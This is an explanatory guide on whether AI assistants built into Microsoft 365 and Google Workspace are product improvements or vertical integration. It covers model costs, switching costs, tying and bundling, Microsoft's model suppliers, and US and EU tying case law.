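# AI Built into Office Suites and Email: Product Improvement or Vertical Integration?

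## Office suites, foundation models and the two readings

An office suite is a set of applications for documents, spreadsheets, presentations, email and meetings that one firm sells together. Most organisations use Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace. Since 2023, Microsoft and Google have both added foundation models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to their suites, so that someone reading email or writing a report can ask the program to summarise or draft text. There are two plausible readings of this change. Either the firms improved a product they already sold, or they used a strong position in office software to enter a second market, where other firms sell AI assistants. The distinction matters to competition authorities because the law rarely prohibits improving a product but sometimes prohibits using a strong position in one market to enter another.

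### Foundation models and the cost of a call

A foundation model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, is a large AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many uses. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, contrast it with a narrow model, such as one that a bank trains to predict whether a customer will default on a loan. Unlike the bank's model, a foundation model can also chat with the customer about a transaction or write a poem. Most of the expense is in the first round of training. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, cite an estimate of more than $100 million for GPT-4. Adapting a finished model to a particular job, called fine-tuning, costs far less.

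An application usually reaches the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another. When a user clicks "summarise this thread" in an email program, for example, the program collects the messages, adds an instruction to summarise them, and sends the text to a data centre where the model runs. The model produces the summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the server sends it back for display. An outside developer who uses an API sends and receives text, as Stucke and Ezrachi describe, and never sees the model's code, its training data or its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. One firm can therefore make the email program and another the model, and the user cannot tell from the screen.

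Most software features are expensive to write but cost almost nothing each time they run. A spelling checker, for example, can run on the user's own computer at no extra cost to its maker. Each call to an AI model, however, uses expensive chips and electricity. Korinek and Vipra (2024) reported in *Concentrating Intelligence* that OpenAI charged $1 for 100,000 tokens of GPT-4o output, a price close to estimates of the company's own cost.

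The cost of one click is negligible, but a large organisation makes many. In mid-2023, according to Vipra and Korinek, OpenAI charged developers $0.0015 per 1,000 tokens sent to the model behind ChatGPT and $0.002 per 1,000 tokens returned. At those prices, summarising a 3,000-token thread in 150 tokens costs just under half a cent. If 10,000 employees each summarise 20 threads a day over 220 working days, they make 44 million calls, costing about $211,000 a year, or $21 per employee. Newer models have replaced that one, and a current assistant may make several calls to answer one request, so the figure is not an estimate of present costs. It does show that the cost grows with use, while the price of a flat subscription does not. The supplier has to recover the difference somewhere, so Step 3 examines the price of the AI inside the subscription.

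### Why organisations rarely change their suite

When the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May 2026, it put the number of commercial users at more than 15 million. Few organisations readily replace the software their staff use every day, for fairly mundane reasons.

Years of past work are stored in the suite's file formats. A rival program can usually open the files, but a spreadsheet full of macros or a contract with tracked changes may come out altered, so somebody has to check. Staff know where things are in the old program, and administrators know its security and access settings. If the organisation switches, both groups have to spend the first months relearning, well before they see any benefit. Organisations also tend to buy for everyone at once, on terms of a year or more, with email, storage and security in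 the same agreement. A department that would prefer a different program can therefore seldom switch, and dropping a single application may save no money.

The value of a suite to an organisation also depends on what its partners use, because clients, suppliers and public bodies send files in the usual format and expect them back in it. A big enough saving could outweigh the costs of conversion and training, but a single buyer can do little to change its partners' habits.

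An assistant may give users another reason to stay with a suite. Stucke and Ezrachi point out that a model can learn to fit its answers to a person's writing style and preferences, and the person would lose that tailoring by switching. The assistant also needs the organisation's emails, files, meetings, permissions and contacts, most of which are already in the suite (Step 4).

Regulators are still collecting evidence on how strong these effects are in practice. In October 2026 the CMA proposed to give Microsoft strategic market status, a designation that lets it impose conduct rules on a firm with entrenched market power in a digital activity. *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software* (Salvador, 2026) reported that, for buyers, the investigation concerns how easily they can combine competing products or change supplier without disrupting their operations. The CMA's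 case page, *Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026), describes customer research on what alternatives buyers have and whether they can switch to them. This research matters because outsiders cannot easily tell whether an organisation stays with a suite because it works well or because leaving would cost too much.

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) points out that the expected productivity gains from AI rest on the assumption that users can switch to the best tool at low cost. Korinek and Vipra add a smaller mechanism relevant to office software: a subscription fee that doesn't vary with use discourages people from multi-homing, or using rival products side by side, because it makes them less likely to sign up with a second provider.

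### One button, three terms

Economists call supplying the model the upstream stage and supplying applications that use it the downstream stage. Vertical integration means that one firm does both. Bundling means selling two or more products together at one price, whether or not buyers can also get them separately. Tying is stricter, because the firm supplies one product only to buyers who also take another.

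The summary button keeps the three apart. If the firm that sells the email program also makes the model that writes the summaries, it is vertically integrated, and would be even if the button were a paid extra that hardly anyone bought. If it buys its calls from an independent laboratory, the button looks and works the same but the firm is not integrated. (Real arrangements are messier. Korinek and Vipra count exclusive contracts between cloud providers and model developers as a type of vertical integration, and Step 1 has to sort out who owns what.)

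A firm that charges a single fee for its email program and AI assistant bundles them, whoever made the model. If it also sells the email program alone for less, customers can decline the bundle. Once it withdraws that cheaper version, nobody can subscribe to the email program without taking the assistant too, and the firm has tied the assistant to the program. A firm can also tie email to the assistant by offering the assistant only to its email subscribers. The first kind of tie hurts firms that sell competing assistants, while the second hurts firms that sell competing email programs.

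Bundling and tying both require two separate products, so a shop that sells shoes in pairs is not tying the left shoe to the right. A company can be vertically integrated even if it sells a single product, as when a carmaker builds its own engines.

### The two readings

If the model is a feature, adding it improves a single product. Email programs have absorbed other functions before. Firms once sold spam filters separately, and hardly anybody would now want an email program without one. A summary is also most useful next to the thread it summarises. With a separate tool, users have to copy text back and forth or give an outside firm access to the mailbox.

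Owning the model can bring savings too. Korinek and Vipra list better quality control, lower transaction costs and protection against hold-up, the risk that a supplier raises its price once the customer has rebuilt its product around the supplier's model. They also list the removal of multiple markups. Suppose 100,000 customers would take an email firm's AI subscription if it were free, each dollar added to the price loses 1,000 of them, and running the model costs $20 per customer. An independent model maker would maximize its profit by charging the email firm $60 per customer. The email firm would then add its own markup and charge $80, and 20,000 customers would subscribe. A single firm that owned both the model and the email service would charge $60 and sell to 40,000. Customers would pay less, and total profit would rise from $1.2 million to $1.6 million.

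The gain exists only if the model maker can charge well above cost. In the same paper, Korinek and Vipra report that the leading laboratories' prices barely cover their variable costs. If the email firm can already buy calls at about $20, it will charge $60 whether or not it owns the model, and integration will remove no second markup. Anyone relying on the markup argument therefore needs evidence about model prices.

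If the model is a product, there are two markets, and a firm strong in one has entered the other. On this reading, the summary button competes with assistants from other firms. Here, "downstream rivals" means those firms as well as sellers of single applications or whole suites. Stucke and Ezrachi's benchmark is a supply chain in which every layer has several rivals and no firm works in more than one layer. They see the largest technology companies moving away from it, using their advantages in data, cloud servers and models to control the programs that consumers and businesses use. The fear is that an organisation will pass over a better assistant because it has already paid for the one in its suite.

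When a strong firm enters a market, buyers gain another seller to choose from, so entry is not harmful in itself. It becomes harmful when the firm engages in foreclosure, which means denying rivals the inputs or customers they need to compete effectively.

A firm that makes both the model and the email program is vertically integrated whether its AI assistant is a feature of that program or a separate product, so the usual contrast between "improvement" and "vertical integration" is a little misleading. The choice between feature and product determines which rivals to look at. If the assistant is a feature, the rivals are the sellers of other email programs and suites. Treating it as a separate product adds firms that sell only an assistant.

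### What Korinek and Vipra argued, and what they left open

The contrast appears in a September 2023 paper by Jai Vipra, then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. The Brookings Institution, which published it, discloses that Microsoft and Google are among its funders. Vipra and Korinek argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because training a leading model is expensive and running it is comparatively cheap, so the average cost falls as sales grow. A firm that dominated that market might extend its power into the markets that use the model, where competition would otherwise keep prices down. Integration also raises the cost of entry, because a newcomer has to invest at more than one stage to match the integrated firm's costs. Vipra and Korinek grant that integration can create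 economies of scale and scope. They also think data gives large technology companies a motive to integrate, because these companies hold emails and documents that are valuable for training.

Vipra and Korinek give the example of Google and Microsoft, which had both put foundation models into their products, including Microsoft Office, Gmail and Google Documents. Microsoft was charging $30 per user per month for its Copilot assistant and Google planned to charge business users the same for its own, which Vipra and Korinek call "a potential harbinger of an emerging duopoly". They write that these integrations "can be interpreted as either product improvements or vertical integration". In their view, the answer depends on whether one sees the AI as a natural extension of email and office products or as a separate product bundled with them, as Microsoft bundled its Internet Explorer browser with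 Windows 95.

Vipra and Korinek do not choose between the two readings. They write that foundation models are at some level "both a product and a feature", and that the balance between the two becomes important if using a model in email or office software creates an entry barrier for other potential producers of that software. They offer no evidence that such a barrier exists and no test for telling an extension from a separate product.

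The condition also covers only firms that might make a rival email program or office suite, and leaves out firms that sell only an assistant. Yet the passage's own comparison with Internet Explorer points to assistant-only firms, since Netscape, the browser's best-known rival, had no operating system to sell. Anyone using the passage to judge a current case has to check both kinds of rival.

Korinek and Vipra (2024) had dropped the product-or-feature question by April 2024, when they revised their argument in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* for a meeting of the journal *Economic Policy*. They observe in the draft that firms are rapidly integrating foundation models into office suites, and that the scope for vertical integration "may continue to grow". They also describe the benefits of integration more fully, alongside the risk of foreclosure. Omitting the passage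 did not amount to retracting it, and the question became more important in practice as AI spread through office software.

The November 2024 version, *Concentrating Intelligence*, repeats the bare statement about office suites but describes a more competitive market. GPT-4 had a clear lead in 2023, but a little over a year later 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra concluded that if competition stayed that fierce, there would be little reason to worry about concentration in the market for foundation models. Their concern about vertical integration also changed. In the 2023 summary they warned that model producers might extend their power downstream; in 2024 they warned that large technology companies with existing market power might integrate with model producers. The later warning fits Microsoft and Google better, since both were strong in office software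 long before they had a foundation model to put in it. The abstract of the version published in *Economic Policy*, Korinek and Vipra (2025), *Concentrating intelligence*, again describes both fierce present competition and economies of scale and scope that may favour concentration later.

Fierce competition among models is reassuring only about the market for models. A company selling a rival assistant can choose from a dozen good models and still find no customers if the organisations it targets keep their email in a suite they will not leave and already pay for that suite's assistant.

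Someone judging a particular case therefore starts by identifying what the supplier has built in and who owns the model (Step 1), then decides whether the AI is a product or a feature (Step 2) and works out its price within the subscription (Step 3). They next ask whether rivals can get what they need (Step 4) and whether shutting them out would be profitable for the supplier (Step 5). They must also assess what users gain (Step 6) before choosing a remedy, or none (Step 7).

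## Step 1: List what has been built in and who owns the model

The inventory should have one line for each AI item a customer can get, including items that have no price. Each line should record whether a customer can buy the item without the suite, whether an administrator can switch it off, and whether the customer can remove it. Removing an item here means moving to a subscription without it and no longer paying for it. People often confuse switching off with removing. If a law firm switches off email summaries to protect confidential messages but its subscription costs the same afterwards, it has not removed them.

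Each line of the inventory also needs a date, because the terms of sale can change. In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) told the CMA that deploying Copilot, its AI assistant, was "an admin-controlled and optional paid add-on". By December Microsoft had replaced the add-on with a different licence, and new customers could no longer buy it.

### Microsoft's several Copilots

Copilot Chat is the version of Copilot that Microsoft offers at no extra charge to people who sign in with a work account. Microsoft gave it that name in January 2025. It answers from the web and whatever the user gives it, whereas the paid licence also lets the assistant search the organisation's mail and files. In September 2025 Microsoft added a Copilot Chat pane to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and OneNote for users without the paid licence. An administrator can block it, but doing so saves no money.

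The paid version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, went on sale to large organisations in November 2023. For three years, customers needed a qualifying Microsoft 365 subscription to buy it. Topedia Blog's *Licensing updates for Microsoft Cloud products* (2026), written by a systems engineer, reports that this requirement ended on 2 December 2026. Microsoft now sells Microsoft 365 Copilot, and a version called Copilot Business, to customers with no base subscription. It no longer takes new orders for the old add-on, but existing customers can still renew it or change the number of licences. The old and new products have nearly identical names but different terms, so an inventory has to record which one an organisation holds.

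The old condition was the kind of tie that affects rival suites, because an organisation that used Google Workspace and wanted Copilot also had to pay for a Microsoft suite. It can now buy Copilot alone, but an assistant designed to search Microsoft 365 may have limited use for a firm that keeps its mail elsewhere (Step 4).

Household subscribers got different terms. In January 2025 Microsoft added Copilot to its Personal and Family plans and raised their price. Subscribers can turn Copilot off in the settings of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, but that does not lower the bill. Existing subscribers who wanted a plan without Copilot had to switch to a "Classic" plan. Australia's competition regulator sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that the company's messages to subscribers had left that option out.

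Microsoft 365 E7 is at the expensive end. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft to Deliver M365 G7 for Government Users on Oct. 1*, gives release dates of 1 May 2026 for the commercial version and 1 October for the government version, G7. Microsoft (2026) told investors on its July earnings call that E7 combines Copilot with E5, previously its top suite; Entra, which manages sign-ins and access; and Agent 365. Microsoft also sells the parts separately, so E7 is a bundle rather than a tie, and a customer who wants the suite without the AI can stay on E5.

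Agent 365 is a tool that administrators use to observe, govern and secure the AI agents their organisation runs, which Microsoft calls a "control plane". An AI agent is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out a task in several steps, such as finding last year's budget, updating the figures and drafting an email to the finance director. Agent 365 does not carry out such tasks itself. Its closest competitors sell management and security software, and administrators may well use it to supervise a rival's assistant. Channel Dive noted that the CMA's investigation began as both packages were reaching customers. The investigation covers bundling, embedded AI tools and restrictions on interoperability.

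The agents are newer. Cowork, which carries out multi-step tasks using an organisation's data, became generally available in June 2026, and Microsoft added usage-based charges in July. *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite* (Spataro, 2026) describes what Microsoft had released or planned by mid-November. Home, a new starting screen in the Copilot app, puts Chat and Cowork behind one text box. Autopilot, an agent that keeps working over long periods, had begun to reach customers in Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. Code, for building software, was due within weeks.

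Home makes it harder to compile the inventory from what appears on screen. Copilot may suggest moving a complex request from Chat to Cowork, and it transfers the task if the user agrees. One conversation can therefore move from a tool with no separate charge to one that Microsoft bills by use. The household and business versions have also become harder to tell apart. Foley (2026) reports in *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'* that Microsoft merged its consumer and Microsoft 365 Copilot apps into a single app with tabs. The terms of sale still differ, so the licence agreement is the reliable record.

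### Google's path from add-on to standard feature

Google first sold its AI for Workspace as a paid add-on, but later dropped the add-on. Duet AI for Google Workspace went on sale in August 2023. Customers needed a Workspace subscription to buy it, but could subscribe to Workspace without it. In February 2024 Google renamed it Gemini, after the model, and offered business customers two versions, Gemini Business and Gemini Enterprise.

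On 15 January 2025 Google put most of those functions into its Workspace Business and Enterprise plans, stopped selling the add-ons and raised the price of the plans (Step 3). The cheapest business plan received a smaller set of functions. In Gmail, Gemini summarises threads, drafts replies and answers questions about the mailbox. In Docs it drafts, rewrites and summarises text, and a side panel can draw on other files the user has stored with Google. In January 2026 Google gave free personal Gmail accounts thread summaries and help with drafting, but kept some newer functions for subscribers to its paid AI plans.

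Administrators can switch Gemini off for everyone or for particular groups. They cannot remove it in the sense used here, because Google no longer offers the same plan without it at a lower price. If Gemini is a separate product, Google ties it to the suite by requiring suite customers to take both, which affects sellers of rival assistants. For three years Microsoft did the reverse, requiring business customers to have its suite before they could buy its assistant.

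Customers can get Gemini without Workspace, through its own app or Google's cloud service. In October 2025, Google launched one such product, Gemini Enterprise, for organisations that want to search several firms' software at once. Google had withdrawn a Workspace add-on of the same name nine months earlier, so a contract or press report that mentions "Gemini Enterprise" has to be dated before it can go into the inventory.

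### Who owns the models

Google's own laboratory, Google DeepMind, trains Gemini, and Google runs the model in its own data centres. Gemini summaries in Gmail are therefore an example of vertical integration by ownership.

Microsoft draws on three sources. The oldest is OpenAI, in which, according to Quartz (2026), it has invested more than $13 billion since 2019. The two companies rewrote their agreement on 27 April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) published the main terms:

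- Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, covering models and products, through 2032. The licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider. They still appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need.
- Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI goes on paying Microsoft a share through 2030, at the same percentage as before but up to a total cap.
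- Microsoft remains a major shareholder.

The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology* puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at 27%. OpenAI also wanted a change. Quartz, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI's head of revenue, Denise Dresser, told staff the original terms had limited the company's ability to reach enterprise customers, whom Microsoft also wants for Copilot.

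Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's intellectual property gives it more than an outside developer gets through an API. On its earnings call for the quarter to March 2026, Microsoft told investors that it was building on OpenAI's technology to improve its products and lower their cost. It gave the example of Researcher, a Copilot agent that prepares reports and now does more reasoning on harder requests.

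The licence and the shares do not make OpenAI a Microsoft subsidiary. In 2025, the CMA found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gone on to acquire control, so the partnership did not qualify for merger review. Channel Dive describes this as clearing the partnership, but the CMA did not rule on whether the partnership harmed competition in office software.

Copilot's second source of models is Anthropic, whose Claude models Microsoft began offering there in September 2025. Spataro writes that employees can now choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic if their organisation's policy allows it. By default, a function called Auto chooses for them based on quality, speed and cost. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic and reported a $3.2 billion gain on that investment in the quarter to June 2026. Google is an investor in Anthropic too, so a shareholding alone is a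 poor guide to whose applications a laboratory's models will support.

The third source is Microsoft itself, whose own models are called MAI. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, reported in July that Microsoft was sending some requests to these models instead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. InternetUA's *Менше витрат на ШІ. Microsoft замінює ChatGPT і Claude власними моделями* (2026), a Ukrainian report relaying Bloomberg, put the number at tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook. This was a small share, since Microsoft had about 30 million paid Copilot seats at the time. If each seat had sent just one request a week, even 100,000 requests would have been only one in 300.

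The share has probably grown since. On the July call, Microsoft said that for the most common tasks in Excel one of its models matched the quality of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at much lower cost, and that another had cut the cost of chips for some image work in PowerPoint by up to 84%. These are Microsoft's own figures, given to investors without the tests behind them, but they do show that it wants to rely more on its own models. It released more models in November and, according to The Agile Brand Guide's *Microsoft Expands Its In-House AI Model Lineup at Ignite* (2026), promoted them on cost per task.

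Microsoft is therefore integrated by ownership for only some requests. A picture in PowerPoint may come from its own model, while a long report comes from OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Auto can change the mix of models without changing what the user sees or what the customer's contract says. An investigator who needs the proportions has to ask Microsoft for its routing records, by task and by month.

### How ownership, contract and purchase change incentives

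The source of the model affects what the supplier pays for additional use. In the earlier example, a model costs $20 per customer to run and an independent maker charges $60. An email firm that owns the model spends only $20 more when it gains a customer, so it has reason to set a low price and encourage use. A firm that buys at $60 has reason to charge more, ration use or look for a cheaper model. A long contract with a fixed annual fee puts a buyer in a similar position to an owner, because each additional customer adds only the running cost. If the contract charges per request, the firm is in the same position as an ordinary buyer.

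Microsoft acts like a buyer towards Anthropic. InternetUA reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called Anthropic a very expensive supplier and wants to reduce and eventually end the spending. Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is less clear. Microsoft has a licence and no longer pays a revenue share, which suggests that an extra request costs it little beyond computing. But InternetUA also reports that Microsoft gets discounts on OpenAI's prices, which would mean that it still pays by use. The markup argument for integration depends on the price per request, which the published terms don't include.

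A model's owner can also refuse to supply it to a rival. Google could withhold Gemini from a firm that sells a competing email assistant, or give that firm a slower or older version. Step 5 examines whether that would be profitable. An ordinary buyer has no such power, so Microsoft cannot stop Anthropic from selling Claude to anyone else. A long contract gives the buyer this power only if it is exclusive, and in April 2026 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. Microsoft could still withhold its own MAI models, which it currently sells to other companies through Foundry, its developer platform.

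Integration also affects investment. An owner keeps the whole benefit of fitting a model closely to its spreadsheet program. An independent laboratory will hesitate to do the same work for a customer who may leave next year, though a contract running to 2032 reduces that worry. But an owner that has spent heavily on training may keep using its own model after a better one appears. Microsoft says it has designed its products so that "every model is substitutable", which lets it switch models and weakens every supplier's bargaining position.

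A shareholding without control has a milder effect. Suppose a customer cancels Copilot, costing Microsoft $10 of monthly profit, and takes ChatGPT instead, earning OpenAI $10. With 27% of the shares, Microsoft recovers $2.70 in the value of its stake and is $7.30 worse off. If the customer goes to Google, Microsoft loses the full $10. Microsoft therefore has somewhat less reason to compete with OpenAI than with Google, but it still has plenty of reason to compete with OpenAI.

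Microsoft's other income from OpenAI reduces the loss further. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. Microsoft's profit from this is smaller, because it has to build and run data centres to earn its cloud income. OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft are also capped. If OpenAI is going to reach the cap before 2030 anyway, an extra ChatGPT subscription brings Microsoft its share sooner but doesn't increase the total paid under the revenue share.

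### OpenAI and Anthropic move into office work

Model makers have been integrating in the opposite direction, from models into applications. In July 2025 OpenAI released an agent in ChatGPT that could produce and edit spreadsheets and presentations and, with the user's permission, work with email through connectors, which let one firm's program read data held in another's. Anthropic followed in September with a feature that lets Claude create Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. In October it released a version of Claude that works in a panel inside Excel, and in January 2026 it launched Claude Cowork, an agent that can organise files on a user's computer and turn notes into a report.

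These products are also vertical integration, but the two laboratories lack an established suite. Their connectors read mailboxes that Google or Microsoft usually hosts, and Claude's Excel panel requires Microsoft's software. The laboratories compete downstream with firms they depend on, and Step 4 examines the terms on which they get access.

Microsoft treats them as competitors. Its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, lists "AI-first application companies" among the competitors to Office but names none. In its submission to the CMA, Microsoft argued that the wide use of assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude is inconsistent with entrenched market power. Microsoft had an obvious interest in saying so, and the user totals it cited for ChatGPT and Gemini mix household with business use. Those totals show that rivals can find users, but not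 that an organisation could drop its suite and rely on one of them.

The same company can appear in several places in the inventory. OpenAI licenses models to Microsoft, buys Microsoft's cloud services, has Microsoft as a shareholder and sells products that compete with Copilot. Anthropic supplies models for Copilot and also sells Claude to the same customers. When Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork in March 2026, it said it had worked with Anthropic to include the technology behind Claude Cowork. A buyer choosing between the two agents may therefore be choosing between two sellers of closely related technology. The choice offers less variety than the two brand names suggest, though it still affects the price and who holds the data.

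### The inventory in December 2026

In the table, "remove" has the strict meaning given above.

| Item | Key dates | Buy alone? | Switch off? | Remove? | Source of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat (work accounts) | Named January 2025; in Office applications from September 2025 | Free with a work account | Yes, by an administrator | No separate price to save | Chiefly OpenAI |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | November 2023; sold without a suite from December 2026 | Yes | Yes, by an administrator | Yes, by ending the licence | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft |
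| Copilot in Personal and Family plans | January 2025 | Yes, as a free app with fewer functions | Yes, in each application's settings | Through a Classic plan, offered to existing subscribers | Chiefly OpenAI |
| Microsoft 365 E7 | May 2026; government version October 2026 | Itself a package; Microsoft sells the parts separately | Copilot, yes | Yes, by moving to E5 | As for Microsoft 365 Copilot |
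| Agent 365 | May 2026 | Yes | Optional purchase | Yes, unless bought within E7 | Not an assistant; manages agents |
| Cowork | June 2026; charges by use from July | Part of Copilot | Yes, by an administrator | Usage charges stop when use stops | Several, including Anthropic |
| Autopilot | Early access from November 2026 | Part of Copilot | Customers opt in | Not yet on general sale | Several |
| Duet AI, then Gemini add-ons | August 2023 to January 2025 | No, required Workspace | Yes | Yes, by not renewing | Google |
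| Gemini in Workspace plans | January 2025 | Yes, as a separate app | Yes, by an administrator | No | Google |

### Where inventories go wrong

The most common mistake is to treat "Copilot" as one product. The business licence is optional, but Microsoft added Copilot to household subscriptions people already had. A lawyer for Microsoft can therefore call Copilot optional, and a critic can say it was added to existing subscriptions, without disagreeing about any fact. Microsoft's accounts don't separate the items either, because its annual report puts Microsoft 365 Copilot in the same revenue line as Exchange, SharePoint and Teams.

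Announced features may not be available yet. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 new features at Microsoft's November conference and found only 76 generally available, most of them for Azure rather than the office applications. Several of the most prominent Copilot features required early access, an extra licence or both. A complaint about a feature that customers cannot yet use would have to rely on a forecast of harm.

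When Copilot sends a request to Claude, Microsoft is buying an input, much as it might buy memory chips. This is not vertical integration, although analysts use that term for any AI in an office suite. Microsoft's 2026 gain on Anthropic shares doesn't change this, because the investment gives it no say over whom Anthropic supplies. A complaint that Microsoft might cut rivals off from Claude would therefore fail at this step, but a tying claim could still succeed if customers have to take an assistant they do not want.

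Microsoft is more than a customer, even though it did not train the models that answer most requests. It has rights over OpenAI's technology until 2032 that ordinary customers lack, and it is moving routine work to its own models. A finding about ownership therefore needs a date and a task, such as "formula help in Excel, December 2026".

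## Step 2: Decide whether the AI is a product or a feature

The inventory in Step 1 records what customers can buy, switch off and remove, but not which entries count as separate products. A tying claim requires two separate products, so a supplier accused of tying will argue that its AI is part of the email program, and its rivals will argue that the AI is a product of its own. Courts have considered the same question about anaesthetists, browsers and media players, but have not settled on one test.

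### Separate demand: *Jefferson Parish v. Hyde*

In 1977 an anaesthetist named Edwin Hyde applied to join the staff of East Jefferson Hospital, near New Orleans. The hospital turned him down because it had agreed to use a single firm for all its anaesthesia. Hyde sued, arguing that the hospital was tying anaesthesia to surgery, since anyone who had an operation there had to use that firm's anaesthetists. The hospital replied that it sold a single service, an operation, which included the anaesthesia.

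In 1984, Justice Stevens wrote for the US Supreme Court's majority that the number of products depends on "the character of the demand for the two items", however closely they work together. The items are two products if enough customers would choose the second separately to make it efficient to sell it that way. Anaesthesia met this test because patients and surgeons often asked for a particular anaesthetist and the hospital billed for the service separately. Hyde still lost because about 70% of patients living in the parish went to other hospitals, which led the majority to conclude that East Jefferson could not force an anaesthetist on anyone.

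Small changes in the wording of the question can reverse the answer. Justice O'Connor, writing for four of the nine justices, would have counted two products only if some customers might want the second without having the first at all. Nobody wants anaesthesia without surgery, so she counted them as one product. By her reasoning, reply suggestions could never be separate from email, because they are useless to someone with no message to answer. The majority asked only whether customers would choose a different seller for the second item. An investigator surveying organisations about AI should follow the majority and ask something like "If your email came without an assistant, at a lower price, would you buy one, and from whom?"

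The Court did not say how many customers are enough. Leaving a function out of software costs little, which suggests a low threshold, but every extra version needs testing and support. A more serious weakness is that evidence of demand usually predates the integration of the two items. A survey taken when spam filters were stand-alone products would have found plenty of demand for them, yet an order to keep them out of email programs would have left most people worse off.

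### A plausible benefit: the 1998 ruling on Windows

In a 1995 settlement with the US Justice Department, Microsoft promised not to make computer manufacturers take another product in order to license Windows, but the settlement let it develop "integrated products". Microsoft then required manufacturers that installed Windows 95 to include its browser, Internet Explorer. The department objected, and a trial judge ordered Microsoft to stop. In June 1998 the federal appeals court in Washington lifted the order, with one of the three judges dissenting in part.

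The majority defined an integrated product as one that combines functions in a way that gives buyers something they could not get by buying the functions separately and combining them themselves. For its combination, Microsoft needed only "a plausible claim that it brings some advantage", not proof that it was better overall. The judges thought courts were poorly equipped to second-guess software design and might block real improvements. They made an exception for products that a firm had merely joined together, and gave the example of a version of Windows designed to crash if someone deleted the browser.

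Almost any AI in an office suite would pass this test, so it cannot separate products from features. A customer can already connect ChatGPT or Claude to a mailbox, so the supplier has to show a benefit beyond that, but it could say that its summary appears in the thread without any setup. The test also ignores harm, so a tiny convenience would be enough even if the integration eliminated every rival. Judge Wald, who dissented, wanted a sliding scale on which stronger evidence of a separate market would require Microsoft to show a larger benefit. Her version would be more useful here, though it is not the law. The majority's ruling also has limited authority in other cases because it interpreted a settlement rather than the antitrust statute.

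### Harms against benefits: the 2001 ruling

By 2001 the government had brought a much broader case, and seven judges of the same court heard the appeal. The trial judge had applied *Jefferson Parish*, found that customers wanted browsers separately from operating systems, and ruled the tie illegal outright. US law lets courts do this under the per se rule, without comparing harms with benefits, when a firm with market power ties two products.

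The appeals court refused to use the shortcut for platform software, meaning software whose main purpose is to run other firms' applications. It objected that the separate demand test looks backwards, because it relies on surveys of what customers wanted before the integration and on the customs of firms that have not integrated. The first firm to combine two things well could therefore lose because nobody had done it before. The judges required the government to prove that the combination's harm to competition among browsers outweighed its benefits. They sent the tying claim back for a new hearing on that basis, but the government dropped it, so no court ever weighed the harms and benefits for Internet Explorer.

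The parties in a case about an office suite would first dispute whether this ruling applies. Word and Outlook run add-ins from other firms, but people buy them to write documents and send email. If a US court decided that a suite is not platform software, *Jefferson Parish* would apply in full, and a supplier with market power would find it much harder to defend the tie by pointing to its benefits. The supplier's position will improve if many agents from other firms come to run inside the suite.

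Weighing is the most sensible of the American approaches, but it also takes the most work. A court needs estimates of what users gain (Step 6) and what rivals lose (Steps 4 and 5), and the market may have changed by the time those estimates are ready. Weighing also doesn't help a company that wants to know in advance whether it may ship a feature.

### The European Media Player judgment

In 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by supplying Windows only with Windows Media Player included. The EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) upheld that finding in September 2007. Davies (2025), in *Innovation or Infringement*, lists the court's four conditions. The two products must be distinct, the firm must be dominant in the market for the tying product, customers must be unable to get the tying product without the tied one, and the tie must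 be capable of excluding rivals.

Microsoft argued that Windows and its media player were not distinct products because nobody wanted an operating system that couldn't play media. The court replied that, by this reasoning, complementary products could never be separate. It cited the earlier *Hilti* case, in which independent firms made nails for nail guns even though the guns' magazines were useless without nails. The judges looked at the nature and technical features of the products, whether other firms specialised in only one of them, how the products had developed and what Microsoft itself did. RealNetworks offered a rival player, and Microsoft distributed its own player as a separate download and made versions for other firms' operating systems. On this evidence, the court treated Windows and the player as two products, even though Microsoft had built the player into Windows.

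Microsoft also pointed out that customers paid nothing extra for the player and did not have to use it, but neither fact helped its case. A supplier that adds AI "at no extra charge" can therefore still face a tying claim in Europe.

The judges accepted that two products can become one in a fast-moving industry, and they assessed the position from May 1999, when the conduct at issue began. An investigator can likewise ask what customers wanted when the supplier added the AI assistant to the office suite, rather than what they are used to three years later.

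The European approach uses more evidence than the American tests but doesn't rank the factors. The existence of specialist firms can't be enough to make a function a separate product, because almost every function has one, including spelling checkers and spam filters. Demand is also easy to misread. When the Commission made Microsoft offer a version of Windows without the player, Microsoft charged the same price for it. Hardly anyone bought it, but few buyers will choose a product with less in it when they save nothing.

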